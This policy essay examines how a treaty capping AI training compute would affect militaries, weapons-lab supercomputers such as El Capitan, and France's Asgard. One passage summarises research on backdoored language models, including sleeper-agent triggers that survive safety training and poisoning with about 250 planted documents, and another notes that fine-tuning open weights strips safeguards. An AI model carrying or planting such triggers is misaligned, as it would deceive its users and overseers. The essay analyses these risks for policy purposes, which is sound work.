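The Pentagon currently has little reason to train a frontier model, because companies already do so with their investors' money. A treaty limiting training compute would change that. The lowest published ceiling would rule out training even DeepSeek-R1, so the military would have to rely on models trained before the agreement, assuming the treaty let anyone keep them. Under the highest ceiling, 10^27 operations, laboratories could still train a model with twice as much compute as Grok 4 used.

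Either way, an uncapped defense pool would be the only place where a government could train a larger model without inspectors noticing. A lower cap would make such a pool more valuable to its owner. The fact that the Pentagon now buys from companies is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what it would do under a treaty, because companies are currently free to train and a treaty would take away that freedom.

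But the ceiling would apply to adversaries too, and Stanley's own standard was only to keep pace with them. Better training methods would also keep improving models below the ceiling, as they improved DeepSeek-R1.

Militaries could also gain a lot from the models they already have. One American official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the Pentagon's portal, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email. Better software and different rules would fix this without any more model training.

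None of this will reassure a government that doubts whether its rivals are obeying the treaty.

### Who wants the state to train its own models

The best-known case for state-run training is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the American government would take over development of the most advanced AI. He argued that it should, because private companies couldn't protect the technology from Chinese spies and shouldn't be trusted to command it. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AI with general, human-level abilities through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

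Both proposals would keep the laboratories involved. Aschenbrenner thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with aircraft manufacturers, and the commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. Both proposals were written for a race rather than for a world in which a treaty limits training, but the reasons behind them would still apply under such a treaty.

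Fear of a rival's hidden program is probably the hardest of these reasons to answer. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that nobody can rule out secret facilities capable of performing between 1.3 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, which is between a quarter and two and a half times Grok 4's training compute. A government that took the upper figure seriously would expect a cheating rival to get well ahead.

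But uncapping its own defense pool would not expose or stop the rival's hidden program. The rival would get the same exemption, so it could move its secret training into a legal building that nobody may inspect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the related argument that a Manhattan Project for AI would alarm other states and lead them to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centers. A large defense site with frontier-scale hardware and no inspectors would look like such a project whatever went on inside.

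The fearful government needs a way to catch up quickly if the treaty fails, and its commercial laboratories already provide one. Inspectors would check their chips while the treaty held, but nothing would prevent the laboratories from doing large training runs once it collapsed. The government could also reconnect pods that had a link limit in the network equipment. If the spy agencies bought 1,300 Blackwell racks under such a limit and later linked them together, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months. That delay would give a cheater a real head start, though perhaps a tolerable one. If the cheater's lead compounded as fast as some researchers fear, two months might be too long for the government to catch up.

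Suppliers refusing to cooperate is a more ordinary problem, and the Pentagon has shown that it can manage it. Using several suppliers makes it less likely that any one of them could leave the military without a model. Michael claims that Maven's users prefer the replacements, and that ChatGPT is generally more popular than Claude, while Grok is faster than both. But he was defending his own decision, and nobody has published a comparison.

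The list of eight companies overstates the number of alternative suppliers. Oracle mainly provides data centers, and Reflection had not released a model when it signed. Approving new suppliers also takes time. Anthropic's vetting for top-secret clearance took 18 months, so a ministry has to clear alternatives before it needs them.

Suppliers might also refuse together, because the same demand could offend all of them. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of refusing in a given year, all three would refuse in the same year about once in a thousand years. A shared objection would make that more likely. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, two of the companies replacing it.

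Hegseth threatened to use several of the government's strong means of persuasion. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Punishment might make the next company more willing to comply, or persuade it to stay out of military work. Anthropic could afford to refuse. The day before Michael's November interview, it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, about 10,000 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

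Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the better protection against a refusal. Once a ministry has the weights on its own disks, the developer has no practical way to withdraw them, and staff can remove restrictions by fine-tuning in a pod. TechSpot reports that this is part of the appeal of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify. The best open models have usually been somewhat behind the best closed ones, but a ceiling on training should narrow the gap by holding back the leaders. Developers can stop releasing weights, and a treaty might restrict open releases, so a cautious ministry would keep copies of several models.

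Access to the weights does not solve the problem of hidden flaws. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when they saw a secret trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. That result gives military leaders a respectable reason to want a model their own government trained from the beginning. Changing suppliers would not help much, because the government conceded, as Judge Lin noted, that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

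State-run training would help less than it seems to, because a government that trained on text from the internet would still be exposed to documents planted by an attacker. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 such documents were enough to give models with up to 13 billion weights a simple hidden trigger, even when the documents were a tiny fraction of the training data. The government would do better to run important questions through models from different developers and look for disagreements, though this would take more computing and could miss a flaw that the models share.

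The remaining reason for a state-run frontier program is secrecy. Aschenbrenner worried that foreign spies could steal a powerful model from the company that trained it. Governments can deal with this by requiring better security at commercial sites, without taking over the training. A ministry may also want to keep its own data from the company's staff, but a single pod could comfortably train on the largest publicly known collection of secret text. The case for a state-run program is stronger if the model itself has to be secret, so that rivals do not know what it can do. But a treaty ceiling is meant to prevent surprises of that kind, so a state that insisted on such secrecy would be asking for an exemption from the treaty.

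A state program would also depend on many of the people who work at the commercial laboratories. The Pentagon is paying for OpenAI's engineers to work inside its headquarters, which suggests that it has too few of its own even to use the models well. Money is a smaller obstacle. At $2 per chip-hour, computing for a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million, which a military with a budget of nearly a trillion dollars could afford. The Pentagon would still have to recruit researchers from the laboratories, some of whom have already taken Anthropic's side in court.

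## Government supercomputers for nuclear weapons work and defense AI

If the American government decided to train a large model itself, it could start with a supercomputer it already owns. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about two weeks. Livermore bought it to simulate nuclear weapons, work that conflicts with a link limit more directly than any other defense mission does.

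### Why weapon simulations need fast links

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Since then it has relied heavily on computer models to judge whether its aging warheads would still work, as the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the warheads, does this work at its Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories.

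A simulation divides the weapon into small cells, called zones, and stores the density, temperature and velocity of the material in each one. It then moves time forward by a tiny step and calculates every zone's new state from its old state and its neighbors', so the steps have to be done in order. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) describes a test of Livermore's Ares code that had 103 million zones and ran for 25,000 steps.

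A large simulation spreads its zones over thousands of chips. Before each step, each chip needs the latest values from neighboring zones on other chips. Radiation requires more communication, because it carries energy so fast that distant parts of the weapon affect each other within a single step. To calculate this, the chips may have to exchange partial results a hundred times per step.

As an invented example, suppose each chip holds 10 million zones, and a pod of 128 chips holds a cube of 1.28 billion. About 7 million zones lie on the cube's surface. If the pod sends 20 numbers of 8 bytes for each surface zone, it must send 1.1 gigabytes at every step. If each step takes one second to compute, the computing for 25,000 steps would take seven hours. Sending the data over a link of one megabit a second would take two and a half hours per step, or seven years for the whole run. If each step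 also needed a hundred rounds of radiation exchange, with one number per surface zone in each round, the run would take 43 years.

Inference on the same chips needs almost no outside traffic. Two of El Capitan's chips can hold the 100-billion-weight example model, so the machine could run about 22,000 separate copies. Based on the Llama figures, a pod generating text sends perhaps 17 kilobytes a second, and the simulation needs about 65,000 times as much traffic.

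Loosening the link limit enough to run the simulation would also allow the low-communication training that the limit has to block, because the simulation sends over 80 times as much data as that training.

Published runs of other physics codes support the general point. *Exascale Implicit Kinetic Plasma Simulations on El Capitan* (2025) describes a simulation of the plasma around planets that ran on up to 32,768 of El Capitan's chips. In tests on several supercomputers, communication gradually reduced efficiency as the runs grew larger. Each El Capitan chip has its own 200-gigabit-per-second network connection, so 128 chips together can send data about 25 million times as fast as a one-megabit-per-second link.

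Under a link limit, the laboratories could still run their smaller simulations. At 10 million zones per chip, the Ares test would fit on 11 chips. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) describes how El Capitan can give all of its more than 11,000 nodes to one job or share them among many users. Some of the shared work could continue inside pods, but the largest runs could not. A job that occupied all of El Capitan for a week would take a single pod almost seven years, even if it fitted in the pod's memory.

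The laboratories also want finer detail. Halving the width of every zone gives eight times as many zones and twice as many time steps, so even with eight times as many chips, the run takes twice as long. The National Academies warn that finer versions of simulations that now take several weeks would take a year or more, and that adding chips to a problem of fixed size soon stops helping because of the time chips spend exchanging data. They also say that directly simulating every relevant length and time scale is out of reach. The laboratories can therefore always make a case for a bigger machine.

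### El Capitan as a training machine

LLNL's *Reference Systems*, Livermore's own description, lists 44,544 MI300A chips. The MI300A, made by the American company AMD, combines a conventional processor and an AI chip. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives the same count for the machine's debut in 2024. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, and the number of processor cores it lists implies about 45,000 chips. The difference changes the calculations below by 1%.

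El Capitan runs at 1.809 exaflops (1.809 × 10^18 operations a second) on the ranking's standard test. It was the fastest computer on the list until China's LineShine overtook it in June, and it remained second in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. The test uses double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits. AI training usually needs only 16 bits or fewer, and the MI300A is much faster at that precision. AMD puts its peak at 981 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about the same as an H100, compared with 61 trillion in ordinary double-precision arithmetic.

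All 44,544 chips together can therefore do at most 4.4 × 10^19 16-bit operations a second, or 1.75 × 10^19 at 40% of peak. At the lower rate, a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4, would take 13 days, and one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would take 11 months. These figures assume that every chip is available, the machine does nothing else, and no time is lost to failures.

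The assumed 40% efficiency may be optimistic, since developers have tuned most training software for Nvidia's chips. But El Capitan has reached 16.7 exaflops, or 38% of its 16-bit peak, on a mixed-precision test, according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. The test uses a different kind of calculation from AI training but also keeps the whole machine busy. At 20% efficiency, the GPT-4 run would still take less than a month.

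El Capitan is no longer a large machine by the standards of commercial AI. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites an estimate that the two biggest AI sites have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s, about 48 times that of El Capitan. But El Capitan is large by the standards of the proposed treaties. It would pass a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 16 hours and one of 10^25 in under a week. It would take 22 months to reach a ceiling of 10^27, so if the rule were that a pool of chips must take at least a year to reach that ceiling, the pool could include El Capitan with its links intact and more than 30,000 other chips of the same speed.

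*Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) reports a physics run on 10,752 nodes of El Capitan during six hours of dedicated access. The machine then switched to classified work, which outsiders could not check.

### The next machines and their AI work

Los Alamos National Laboratory has ordered two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. The laboratory says Mission will do only classified work and replace an older machine, Crossroads. HPE, the manufacturer, says Mission will be four times as fast as the previous system. Nvidia describes Vision as a system for unclassified research, where scientists can test methods and train models before they move to more sensitive work.

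The new chips make the conflict with a training limit worse. By Nvidia's preliminary specifications, a Rubin chip does about 33 trillion double-precision operations a second. That is roughly half the rate of an MI300A, but Rubin does 16-bit operations about four times as fast as the MI300A. A Rubin machine that matched El Capitan's double-precision speed would be more than seven times as fast as El Capitan at AI training, and could complete the Grok 4 training run in six or seven weeks.

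The AI work that the laboratories describe looks much smaller than this. NNSA expects the Los Alamos machines to run AI agents alongside simulations. An agent might set up a simulation, read the results and choose the next one, all of which is inference. In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would install an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, an existing Los Alamos supercomputer. Running that model is also inference. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* reports that NNSA will run its first Genesis Mission projects in a classified cloud that it built with Amazon. The Genesis Mission is the administration's program for AI in science.

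The laboratories also train models on the output of simulations, so that a quick prediction can replace a slow calculation. Brian Spears and colleagues at Livermore reported in 2025 that a model trained on about 150,000 simulations had predicted a 74% chance of success for the fusion experiment that first produced more energy than its lasers delivered. Engineers can use similar methods to compare many designs. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had used AI, supercomputing and 3D printing to develop a flight test vehicle, Aires Tide, quickly and at lower cost. Such models can be far smaller than language models, and one pod should be able to train most of them.

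Livermore already has a separate machine for such work, the Matrix cluster, which combines AI with ordinary scientific computing. It has 112 H100s, fewer than the 128 in the pod that Scher and Thiergart propose. Sandia's new Cronus is the laboratory's largest AI-capable system built on current Nvidia chips, according to Sandia Lab News (2026). Most of Sandia's calculations, however, are still high-precision modeling.

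NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said that the agency had been the world's main customer for supercomputers for 30 years because of its work on thermonuclear weapons, but that with AI the government "can no longer set the pace" (FedScoop, *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*). He wants the agency to keep up by using industry's products. The weapons laboratories therefore need a frontier-scale machine for simulation, and their AI work would mostly fit under a cap.

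### France's Asgard

In September 2025, France opened Asgard, a classified supercomputer built specifically for AI, at Mont-Valérien, a fortified military site just outside Paris. The defense ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, runs it, according to OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), an AI-generated summary.

When the French Ministry of the Armed Forces ordered Asgard from HPE and the telephone company Orange in 2024, it said it was buying computing capacity to "train and specialize" AI models. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* adds that Asgard will also run models that cannot leave a secure site. French defense companies can use it too. Asgard is therefore the best public example of a military that has bought a large computer partly to train models on secret data itself, rather than leave the training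 to a company.

The ministry describes Asgard as the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe. Its possible size can be roughly estimated from France's defense AI budget. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale in January 2025, the chairman put that budget at more than €2 billion by 2030, covering Asgard and several other large projects. A tenth of that would buy about 7,000 H100s at 2025 prices. They could repeat GPT-4's training in under three months but would need almost six years for Grok 4's. Asgard may well be smaller than this estimate.

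Most of the work is probably specializing existing models rather than training new ones. In January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement to use the models of Mistral, a French company that trains large language models, and AMIAD can adapt those inside a single pod. A link limit would split 7,000 chips into about 55 separate pods, each of which could train a model on more text than Unit 8200 reportedly had. France could no longer train one large model on all the chips, which would leave it less protected against a supplier that refuses its terms. That loss seems tolerable with a French supplier available, but the government called its machine a "sovereign architecture" and would probably object.

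France runs its nuclear weapons simulations and its military AI on separate machines. CEA's *Defence computing facilities* describes the simulation machine, EXA1, which was installed at Bruyères-le-Châtel in 2021 and has a speed of 35 petaflops, or 0.035 exaflops. A treaty that required this separation would therefore have a precedent.

### Chips without fast low-precision arithmetic

A treaty could let simulation machines keep their fast links if their chips were poor at training AI. The chips would do double-precision arithmetic quickly but gain little speed at 16 bits and below, and AI depends on that gain.

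LineShine comes fairly close to this. It uses only conventional processors and reaches 2.198 exaflops in double precision, more than El Capitan. On the mixed-precision test it reaches 7.92 exaflops, which is only 3.6 times its double-precision speed, while El Capitan speeds up more than nine times. The table compares the two with a hypothetical El Capitan that runs no faster at lower precision than in double precision. The first column assumes 40% of the 16-bit peak. The others use measured benchmark speeds, which real training would probably not reach.

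| Training run | El Capitan as built | LineShine | El Capitan, double precision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 hours | 35 hours | 6 days |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 13 days | 29 days | 4 months |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 11 months | 2 years | 9 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 22 months | 4 years | 17 years |

A chip that multiplies 64-bit numbers can also train a model with them, so restricting precision cannot make a machine slower at training than at simulation. The double-precision version would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is well below the highest proposed ceiling but 57 times the lowest. Precision limits would therefore keep a weapons laboratory away from the frontier but would not be enough to enforce a strict treaty.

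The harm to the mission depends on how much simulation relies on low precision, which at present seems to be very little. At low precision, rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps and spoil the result. Sandia's managers worry about losing double precision, not low precision, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*.

Many codes do not use all the arithmetic speed available to them. *Early Performance Results on 4th Gen Intel(R) Xeon (R) Scalable Processors* (2022) reports that many of Los Alamos's codes spend much of their time waiting for memory. The laboratory therefore built Crossroads from conventional processors with faster memory. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists El Capitan at 17.41 petaflops on a test meant to resemble real simulations more closely than the standard test does. That is about 1% of its speed on the standard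 test. Extra 16-bit arithmetic would not speed up a code that is waiting for memory.

Switching chips does not always require rewriting all of a program's code. MARBL, a newer Livermore program that simulates matter at extreme pressures and temperatures, as in fusion experiments, runs well on both conventional processors and AI-type chips from a single set of source files, according to *Comparing Cross-Platform Performance via Node-to-Node Scaling Studies* (2025).

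But low precision may become more useful. The mixed-precision test solves a large set of equations mostly in low precision, then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a double-precision one. Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues developed another method, which splits each 64-bit number into several short ones and combines the products. Nvidia is counting on this kind of emulation to make up for Rubin's weaker double-precision hardware. Emulation works best for multiplying large tables of numbers, so it would help some codes a lot and memory-limited ones hardly at all. Once Los Alamos has adapted its codes to Rubin, a limit on low-precision computing could hinder its work much more than it would today.

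Supply is the more immediate problem. Chip companies design mainly for AI customers, and the weapons laboratories are a small market. Nvidia says it remains committed to scientific computing, and AMD is releasing a version of its chips for that purpose. Sandia Lab News (2026) reports that Sandia is also testing a prototype with 128 chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli startup. As of May, the laboratory planned to decide in the fall whether to try the chips on problems closer to real weapons work. A treaty that required chips of this kind might give manufacturers a reason to keep making them, though at a higher price.

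Inspectors would have to check conventional processors too, because some include circuits for AI. In the Intel processors used in Crossroads and in Livermore's Dane cluster, these circuits can in theory do 16-bit operations 32 times as fast as the processors do double-precision ones. Dane's double-precision peak is 10.7 petaflops, so in 16-bit arithmetic it could in theory match about 350 H100s, four times the number that a pool could hold under the lowest ceiling. A treaty would have to limit the ratio between the two speeds for every type of chip.

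### A separate category with inspection

The parties could instead leave the chips as they are, put simulation machines in their own category, and inspect them closely enough to show that nobody was training models on them. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work, as they would at a commercial data center. Scher and Thiergart write that the operator would then have to show that too few unchecked chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

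Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 98% of the computing time each year on a machine like El Capitan. Under the lowest ceiling, they would have to account for 99.8%. Rerunning samples of the work to check it would also expose warhead designs, which nuclear states guard more closely than almost anything else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids those states to help non-nuclear states build weapons, so they could not legally show weapons code to an ordinary international inspector.

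Less revealing measurements might be enough. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption could distinguish training from other work when a government is trying to hide it. Counting 16-bit operations looks more promising, at least for simulation codes that seldom use them. A tamper-resistant part on each chip could keep the count and release only the yearly total, from which a rival could learn very little about a warhead. A state could evade the count by training in double precision, but only at the speeds in the table's last column. However, nobody has built a secure version of such a counter, and simulations that mix precisions would use up part of the 16-bit allowance.

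If it worked, the simulations could continue much as they do now. The laboratories would have to move their training and language models to capped machines, as France has done and as Livermore has partly done with Matrix. They would lose some convenience where AI and simulation work closely together, such as when a small neural network replaces one part of the physics at every step. Such simulations would need an exception for running the network, and the 16-bit count would rise with every step.

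### A limit on how many there are

Counting the supercomputers is simpler, since machines this large are hard to hide and their owners usually announce them. A treaty might allow each nuclear-armed state one large simulation machine that is exempt from the link limit but not connected to other sites.

A single El Capitan would exceed most of the proposed ceilings. If the cap instead applied to chips, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would allow about 800 MI300As. Their double-precision peak would be 49 petaflops, more than EXA1 had in 2021. A job that takes El Capitan a week would take these chips more than a year. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would allow 80 chips, with a peak of about 5 petaflops, half as much as Dane. The same job would then take over ten years.

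France's example suggests that a nuclear state can maintain its warheads with much less computing power than El Capitan provides, though France has fewer types of warhead than the United States. American laboratories also worked for decades with slower machines. Under a hardware cap, they would have to return to coarser simulations and accept larger uncertainties about how warheads age. Some officials would cite that uncertainty as a reason to resume explosive tests, which a rival would probably find more alarming than a supercomputer. James Laros, who runs Sandia's program for testing new kinds of computer, told Republic World that "the mission is not optional", and weapons laboratories would make the same argument in treaty negotiations.

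Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the United States could keep El Capitan but would have to limit its later supercomputers. Mission and Vision would have to fit within the remaining allowance alongside the intelligence agencies' systems, and a Rubin successor with El Capitan's double-precision speed would alone exceed the whole allowance. To keep increasing simulation speed, the laboratories would then need chips with weaker low-precision arithmetic, which would add much less to the country's AI training capacity.
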